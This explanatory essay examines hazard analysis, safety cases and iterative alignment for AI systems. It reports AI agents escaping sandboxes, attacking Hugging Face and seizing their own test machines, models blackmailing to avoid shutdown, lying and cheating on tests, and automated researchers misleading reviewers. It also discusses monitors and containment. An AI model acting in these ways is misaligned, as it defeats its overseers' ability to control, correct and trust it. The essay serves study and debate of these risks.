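Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, examined the company around the model, asking how it could lose control of the AI agents that write its code. Losing control meant that staff could no longer limit, check, reverse or stop the agents' changes in time to prevent serious harm. The researchers could not estimate a probability, because no such catastrophe has happened and there is no agreed way to break one down into steps.

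Researchers used the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, reports on particular models, and legislation to describe how a generic company governs its AI. They then analysed this description with STECA, a relative of STPA for systems that exist only in outline. In STECA, the analyst checks whether each control has someone to exercise it, whether that person gets the necessary feedback, and whether different controllers' responsibilities fit together.

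They found about 50 gaps. The documents were fairly detailed about technical controls, such as sandboxes and limits on access, but much vaguer about who sets the rules. Four actions had no named owner:

- keeping the policy on access up to date
- assessing catastrophic risks and summarising them every quarter
- pausing, restricting or rerouting the use of AI
- reporting incidents

California law already requires the risk assessments and summaries, so outsiders should be able to check who is responsible for them. The missing authority to pause is more worrying. The documents name a role that can allow temporary deployment before an audit, but none that can restrict a model's use.

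The paper dates from June 2026, when OpenAI's on-call staff advised that the ExploitGym test could continue after an alert. Someone with clear authority to pause the test might have stopped it, but only if colleagues had told them about the agents' message board.

Carlucci and colleagues also found that the documents did not say who writes the policies that sandboxes and access controls enforce. Reviewers check each change to the code, but nobody is responsible for checking the combined effect of all the changes and exceptions. The researchers explored this with a method devised by Hollnagel, Leveson's opponent, for analysing how ordinary variations in work can combine to cause harm. Staff may grant one reasonable exception after another until the safeguards offer little protection, much as NASA waived its launch constraint flight by flight before *Challenger*.

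These are gaps in public documents, and Carlucci and colleagues accept that a company may have people in these jobs without saying so. They have not confirmed any of the problems inside a real company, and they did not rank them because ranking would require data that only developers hold. They also warn that other analysts could draw a different control structure from the same sources and find different hazards. We can therefore infer little from the number 50 about how dangerous any company is, but a company could close several of the gaps just by publishing who is responsible.

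### OpenAI's safety cases

Hazard analysis gives a company a list of dangers, and a safety case is the company's argument that it has dealt with them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. Safety cases are common in aviation and nuclear power. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also ties the argument to a given context, so a case for using a model inside a company would not justify releasing it to the public.

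A safety case shifts the burden of proof to the people who want to proceed. The night before *Challenger* flew, Thiokol's engineers in effect had to convince managers that the launch was dangerous. Under a safety-case rule, the people who wanted to launch would have had to show that it was safe, and they had no earlier flight in such cold weather to cite as evidence.

On 28 September 2026, eight days after one of its agents contacted an outside chatbot, OpenAI proposed something similar for AI training. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to complete structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and whatever earns a reward is strengthened. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous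 for AI as for aircraft or reactors.

According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a safety case would have to cover alignment, containment and monitoring. For alignment, the developer would search the training tasks for flawed ones that a model could pass by cheating, and track whether the model recognises tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that a run should be blocked if the model recognises tests too often, and that automated graders should not see the model's reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.

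For containment, the developer would use partly trained versions of the model to attack its own sandboxes and every service the model could touch. It would also log the agents' activity in storage that nobody can alter. For monitoring, it would have to show that it can catch known kinds of misbehaviour. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged an urgent alert in time.

OpenAI would also require another member of the team to write a dissent that looks for holes in the case, and the people running the training to reply. Kroll and colleagues think organisations should reward such relentless critics, whom they call "curmudgeons". A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist would then review the case, and any of them could veto the run. The company would need a plan to pause every affected run at once if something, such as a new security flaw, later undermined the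 case.

This would fill one of the gaps that Carlucci and colleagues found, because people in three named roles could stop a run. But all three are senior managers at the same company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi says that ideally the board and technical staff would have vetoes too.

A dissent is also useful only if people feel free to write it. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI dismissed, write that the handling of their dismissals made former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme. This is one side of a dispute, but an employer that wants honest dissents would need to address that fear even if it had good reasons for the dismissals.

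Outside assessors can test parts of the argument. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo Research will examine four claims in its pilot at OpenAI:

- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable.

The last claim has to carry much of the weight, because the third means little without it.

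Most of OpenAI's requirements match something that went wrong earlier in the year, such as the impossible tasks, the shared package server, the unheeded June alert and the falsified logs. To that extent the guidelines are a product of fly-fix-fly. A good hazard analysis should also find dangers that have not yet caused trouble.

The September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, that it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release.

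### What the analysis leaves out

Hazard analysis depends on knowing what each part of a system can do. The designers of the missile silo's elevator had four cases to check, and the analysts of Leveson's chemical plant had 16 questions. An agent with a command line can enter any command its computer accepts, so nobody can draw up a comparable list. Nobody has a theory of trained networks that predicts which commands the agent will choose, either.

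Carlucci and colleagues therefore drew the agent as a single box between the engineers and the company's code. They had similar trouble with Hollnagel's method, which assumes that machines behave much the same way each time. They had to set that assumption aside for AI agents. The method also assumes that nobody is deliberately working against the controls, so its results would not cover a model trying to evade them.

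MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* makes the objection more strongly. It accepts that developers can list worrying scenarios and watch for early signs of each, but argues that the list will be incomplete in ways that could be fatal. A system that surpasses people in unprecedented ways may do things nobody could have expected. Thezvi has the same worry about OpenAI's guidelines, which list risks one by one. He calls them a good list to aim for, but doubts that following them all would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

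OpenAI had already encountered a mild form of the problem. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a task for a long time. When a limited number of staff used it, it failed in ways that the tests before deployment had not captured, so the company had to run the model to learn which tests it needed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and added safeguards before restoring limited access.

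The objection is sound, so developers learn much more from hazard analysis about the organisation than about the model. But in 2026 many of the faults were in the organisation. A diagram of OpenAI's training system would have shown one server that supposedly isolated agents could all write to and read from. An analyst who knew nothing about neural networks could have asked what the agents might pass to one another. This is easy to say in hindsight, and nobody could have predicted from a diagram that agents would attack Hugging Face to find out how a test was scored. Still, closing the shared channel would have made it much harder for them to work together.

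### Removing the hazard

Analysts do not have to predict whether a model will choose a dangerous action if that action is unavailable to it. The Therac-20's protective circuits, for example, prevented overdoses from a software error that nobody had diagnosed. The Air Force's 1962 missile specification put designing out a hazard ahead of controlling it. Kroll and colleagues favor the same order, and they think AI research pays too little attention to designing hazards out.

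One way to design out a hazard is to give agents less access. OpenAI now thinks the responsible course is to train frontier models with no live internet access, and it has cut off the whole computing cluster instead of relying on each sandbox. This improves on the arrangement that agents got around in May and July, when the sandboxes were offline but used a server that was online. However, a software perimeter can also have flaws, so OpenAI has its strongest models continually try to get out.

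Those attempts cannot prove that the perimeter will hold. If a company expects to start five million agent runs and wants fewer than one escape on average, the chance of an escape must be below 1 in 5 million per run. By the rule of three, showing this would take 15 million realistic trials without an escape, and a more capable model would need new trials. The case for containment therefore has to rest mainly on showing that there is no route out.

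Developers can also reduce an agent's autonomy. An agent that can draft bank payments but not send them cannot empty the account on its own, however it was trained. This safeguard still depends on the person who sends the payments reading them first.

More slack would give people time to use the controls they have. OpenAI says its "control room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command, but in September two hours passed between the alert and the decision to stop. If a company delayed every irreversible action, such as a deletion or a payment, by 45 minutes, staff could take the full 30 minutes that OpenAI allows for checking a severe alert and still cancel the action, provided the alert came promptly. But a job with ten such actions in sequence would take seven and a half hours longer.

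Limiting an agent's access does not remove the difficulty for good, because access is much of what makes an agent useful. OpenAI's employees let models use the wider internet, the company's messages and its code. OpenAI says it relies more on alignment once models have this access, so the question of how they will behave returns. A model trained offline may also encounter situations online unlike those in its training, and code it wrote in a sealed sandbox may later run on connected machines.

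Restrictions also slow work, including safety research. In August OpenAI said that a significant number of projects remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems, and that it was moving safety and alignment work first. After the September escape it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It says its new requirements slow releases.

A company that accepts such delays may lose ground to rivals that do not. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI cited this risk on 30 November when it proposed industry-wide limits. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before building models beyond each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

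OpenAI wants to set the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would play.

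## How defenders of iterative alignment answer

Safety engineers want to analyze a system before it operates because they expect mistakes to do serious harm. Some alignment researchers answer that most mistakes with AI have done little harm, and that correcting them has made models behave better.

### Small steps

Early in 2025 Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, was worried enough to write an internal memo. Developers were using much more reinforcement learning, and some models trained this way behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of the models he lists would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike writes that the memo "didn't age well".

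His main evidence comes from automated audits. One AI model acts out a scenario meant to tempt a second model, such as a shutdown that the second model can prevent only by harming people, and a third model judges how the second behaved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models released that May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. After Anthropic added some training data on harmful behaviour by agents, the measured rate of such behaviour fell to almost zero and stayed there.

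Leike also has a partial answer to the worry that models behave well only because they recognise tests. Anthropic found that one set of training data had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. When the company removed that data, the model became less aware of tests and also less misaligned.

He expects AI to become as good as people at alignment research through many small improvements, so Anthropic can improve its safeguards along with its models. On this view, developers need a system they can trust that is as good at alignment research as they are, and they don't have to align a superintelligence themselves. They can check the system's work because it is in their own field.

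Adrià Garriga-Alonso is more optimistic. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, he quit his AI safety job in December 2025 because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. He thinks people can fail at alignment many times and recover, because new models cost too much, improve too slowly during training and differ too little from previous ones for any single model to gain a decisive advantage over humanity. In *Alignment will happen by default. What’s next?*, he argues that models learn what people consider good from the text they train on, so a well-behaved model can help supervise and align the next. He says he is "not fully convinced" of his own thesis.

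*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes how such a chain might work. Developers would first train agents to do research tasks that take a human expert 12 months. They would then ask those agents to build a system that people could trust with 24-month tasks, and so on, so that no system would have to align one much more capable than itself.

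A safety engineer would reply that small steps can still lead to a sudden accident. If a tank bursts at 20 times atmospheric pressure, an operator who raises the pressure one atmosphere at a time will see nothing unusual at 19. Engineers know where to stop because they understand how the steel behaves under pressure. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a similar worry about AI. Transformer quotes him as writing that problems seem especially likely when AI systems go from being less powerful than humans to more powerful, because they then have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they do.

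Developers also need time to learn from each step. Suppose a fault takes 90 days of use to appear. A company that releases a model every 120 days will see it before the next release, but one that releases every 30 days will already have released three successors, probably with the same fault. Leike himself warned in January that automated research might make progress much faster and leave little time.

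Garriga-Alonso's point about decisive advantage covers only part of the danger. Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* distinguishes four kinds of decisive advantage, and a single agent's ability to take over is one of them. About 700 agents worked together in the attack on Hugging Face, though nobody had planned for them to act as a group. According to Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, they ended up taking over the computers that ran their own tests, and the main things missing from a real takeover attempt were the ambition to take over fully and a view of people as obstacles.

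This approach works only if each AI system passes its good behaviour on to its successor. If each handover has a 95 per cent chance of success and nobody can repair a failure, the chance that ten in a row succeed is about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent per handover, it is about 90 per cent. The defenders expect errors to shrink, because a partly aligned system that follows instructions would help to build one that follows them better. If errors grow instead, the chance of success is lower than these figures. A commenter on the essay objected that people cannot easily tell whether an AI researcher's changes improve its successor or help it to escape oversight.

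### Planted faults

Defenders can also say that they don't wait for accidents. Much alignment research consists of deliberate tests, and some of the most useful involve model organisms, which are models in which researchers have planted a fault so that they can measure whether a remedy works. Leike's colleague Evan Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, calls them "a testing ground for iteration".

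In one experiment Hubinger describes, researchers gave a model documents about an invented kind of AI system that flatters whatever program scores its answers. They then trained the model to show some of the traits in the documents, and it picked up the others too. He hopes good traits will spread the same way, so that developers could train the ones they can check and the model would pick up the rest.

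Researchers have also learned how cheating in training spreads to other behaviour. In Garriga-Alonso's explanation, a model that cheats seems to conclude that it is bad, and then misbehaves elsewhere. When Anthropic's researchers told a model that cheating was acceptable in that exercise, training produced less misbehaviour in general. Researchers probably would not have found this remedy through users' complaints.

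The usual complaint about fly-fix-fly, that it relies on accidents in service, does not apply to research with planted faults. But planted faults teach researchers about natural ones only if the two are alike. The Mars Polar Lander's software passed a test with a stuck sensor, but a brief false signal from working sensors probably destroyed the lander.

Hubinger thinks the natural faults found so far have been the easy ones, because models wrote their bad intentions in their reasoning and researchers could provoke the behaviour with invented scenarios. He expects more capable models to hide such faults better. He worries most about models trained to pursue goals in the world over long periods, such as running a business, because that training rewards gathering money and influence. When he wrote, developers had done little such training, so he wanted researchers to build model organisms of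 the problem before it arose naturally, which is close to what hazard analysts do.

Evidence is mixed on whether correction removes a fault or hides it. Garriga-Alonso cites a 2025 experiment by Cundy and Gleave, who trained a model against a detector that looked for signs of lying in its internal activity. The rate of lying fell from 25 to 5 per cent, whereas Yudkowsky's warning about detectors would lead us to expect a model that lied just as often but escaped detection. However, the researchers could measure those rates only because they knew which answers were lies, and developers will not always know that about a more capable model. Christiano also reports that models penalised for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

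### Experiment before theory

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker doubts that researchers can solve alignment by thinking about it in advance, and expects them to find nothing deep without working on the systems themselves. Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* quotes his objection to AI 2040, a proposal to pause development once AI reaches a high level and use that AI for alignment research before continuing. Decker compares alignment to aviation, which he thinks has no grand theory of why aircraft crash. Engineers find that metal fatigue broke an engine, require inspections and move on to the next problem. They also test in advance, add redundancy and watch for warning signs. If someone invented flying saucers, he writes, engineers would make them safe by "exactly the same methods".

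The history of missiles partly supports him. The Air Force tested Atlas and Titan heavily, and system safety added analysis to that testing. Alignment theorists have also given companies few usable methods, whereas experiments have exposed real flaws. A commenter on the reply to Yudkowsky and Soares recalls an early test of training from human feedback, in which a simulated hand learned to look like it was holding a ball because graders could not tell the difference.

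But Decker's own example depends on theory. Inspections prevent fatigue failures because engineers know that repeated stress makes cracks grow and can work out how often to look for them. Early steam engineers had no such knowledge of boilers, so their safety devices were not enough. Decker's flying saucers also have a precedent. The Air Force applied its aircraft method to a new kind of machine, the missile, and found the method inadequate.

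Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asks whether patching would work on Decker himself. He imagines Decker enslaved by slow, dim demons who beat him for mistakes and escape attempts until he learns to avoid both. The demons then plan to make a million copies of him, along with copies of his friends, and give them all great strength. Decker's good behaviour while he was weak and outnumbered is poor evidence of what the copies will do. The story assumes that the slave wants to escape, though, and Garriga-Alonso denies that today's models have any such wish. He points out that they cannot yet hide their reasoning well and that nobody has seen them plotting to take over the world.

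Some researchers are working on both theory and experiment. Christiano leads the Alignment Research Center, which is developing a theoretical plan in case today's methods fail completely. Hubinger wants a science of generalisation that would predict a model's behaviour from its training, and he expects to build it from experiments on model organisms. If it succeeded, AI developers would have something like the engineer's knowledge of steel. The remaining disagreement is whether companies should wait for that knowledge before building more capable models.

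### Automated researchers

In August 2026 researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme reported that AI could do much of the fixing itself. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten known problems, including deception, flattery, power seeking and reward hacking, and for each picked a small, freely available model with plenty of room to improve.

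They then gave each problem to five automated researchers, agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent read a survey of earlier work, proposed a training method, and had to describe it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitor checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as using the test questions or copying a stronger model's answers. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents shared their results and kept trying new methods for up to 48 hours.

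The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues calculated the share of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score that the training had closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. If a method closes 60 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 43 per cent, but the geometric mean is 33 per cent. The geometric mean drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. Agents therefore gained little by concentrating on the easiest test.

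For all ten problems, the top-scoring method also improved the model's results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains held when Chen and colleagues applied selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. In conversations where another AI model tried to provoke the bad behaviour, the trained models did better in almost every case. But when the agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to new tests.

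The study also compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had published on one of the ten problems. These researchers spent up to eight hours each and produced 30 ideas on seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. An automated researcher cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a human.

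Chen and colleagues don't consider this a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflated it. If 150 equally good methods had a typical measurement error of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average.

The fixes probably also made the model worse at following instructions. The best method for each of the ten problems lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Each drop on its own was small enough to be due to chance, so the methods passed the study's check on general ability. But if the methods had no effect and the ten results were independent, the chance that all ten scores would fall is about 1 in 1,000.

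In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct all ten problems at once in an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. It tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used about 2,400 training examples and scored 65 per cent in automated audits, while the released model, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 per cent. This is the most direct support so far for Garriga-Alonso's idea that one model can help align the next. But the experiment covered only one small step up in capability, used a model that had already received some alignment training, and did not check whether the gains would last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks.

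The study provides little evidence about problems nobody has learned to measure. Even the unseen benchmarks tested for the same ten problems in a different form. Chen and colleagues say that their agents have nothing to work on when a problem has no benchmark, and that some problems lack one because they are new or were too minor in weaker models. Someone first has to notice the problem and devise a test. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) says this is often the hardest part of the research and expects it to be harder to automate.

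Faster fixes also speed up only part of the loop. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI lost weeks because its staff did not act on what they had seen, and faster retraining would not have made them stop the test. After the attack, better training methods might well help the company correct what its reinforcement learning had rewarded.

Chen and colleagues found that their automated researchers also cheated, in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent reran the same model hoping to get a better score by chance, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer. None of the cheating affected the reported methods, but Chen and colleagues warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

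### What the defenders concede

Leike says developers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman, so people can still read and judge their output. Once people can't, improving a model will be like raising its score on a test nobody can see or fully trust. Anthropic spent much of 2025 studying tasks whose results people find hard to grade, and made little progress.

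To automate alignment research, Leike suggests letting models try many ideas and repeat the most interesting experiments many times. A reader of his essay replied that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model may repeat the same subtle error. Dung and Mai found the same weakness in safeguards that fail together. Carlsmith also wants to automate alignment research, but in *Can we safely automate alignment research* he warns that developers may not put in enough money, staff or time.

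Hubinger uses his colleague Chris Olah's scale of alignment difficulty. If developers only have to train away easily detected misbehaviour, alignment will be about as hard as building a steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to manage. He thinks it could still be as hard as the Apollo programme. The steam engine comparison is less reassuring than it sounds, because steam engines kept exploding for decades while engineers learned from the accidents.

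Since the summer, several defenders have sounded more worried. In September, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the AI companies of gambling with people's lives, Hubinger wrote that Anthropic did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. Days later Amodei called on companies and governments to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). Their call suggests that small, slow steps are not assured.

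Christiano had defended learning from experiments against Yudkowsky, but in his November lectures he argued that no available remedy for cheating could yet be relied on. He put the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if companies built AI as fast as they could, and thought they should probably slow down now. He had not given up on experiments; much of his evidence came from them and from the year's incidents.

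### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides want experiments, tests before release and more time. They agree that developers can correct misbehaviour they can see, and that the hardest problems will come when people can no longer check a model's work.

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "iteration" for different activities. OpenAI means learning from released products. The safety engineers' complaints apply most directly to this, because mistakes there harm outsiders. Hubinger means repeated laboratory trials on faults that researchers have planted, which engineers would regard as ordinary testing. Garriga-Alonso also means using each model to help align the next. Safety engineering has little experience of that, because the systems it has dealt with, such as missiles, did not help design their successors.

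Other disagreements are about facts, and the evidence is divided:

| Question | Evidence for the defenders | Evidence for the critics |
|---|---|---|
| **Will each model be only slightly more capable than the last?** | Progress up to early 2026 came in small steps | Companies have begun to automate AI research, which may speed it up |
| **Do planted faults resemble natural ones?** | Experiments on them led to a remedy for misbehaviour that spreads from cheating | The natural faults studied so far were easy to see |
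| **Does correction remove a fault?** | Training against a lie detector cut lying from 25 to 5 per cent | Some models penalised for cheating learned to cheat more cleverly |
| **Can automated researchers fix faults that nobody can measure?** | None yet | Anthropic made little progress on tasks that are hard to grade |

Even if researchers settled these questions, people would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Transformer reports that in January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50 per cent to 5–8 per cent. An optimist can take that as a sign that iteration is working. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also thinks safe AI is possible, says companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match the risks that people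 accept from nuclear reactors.
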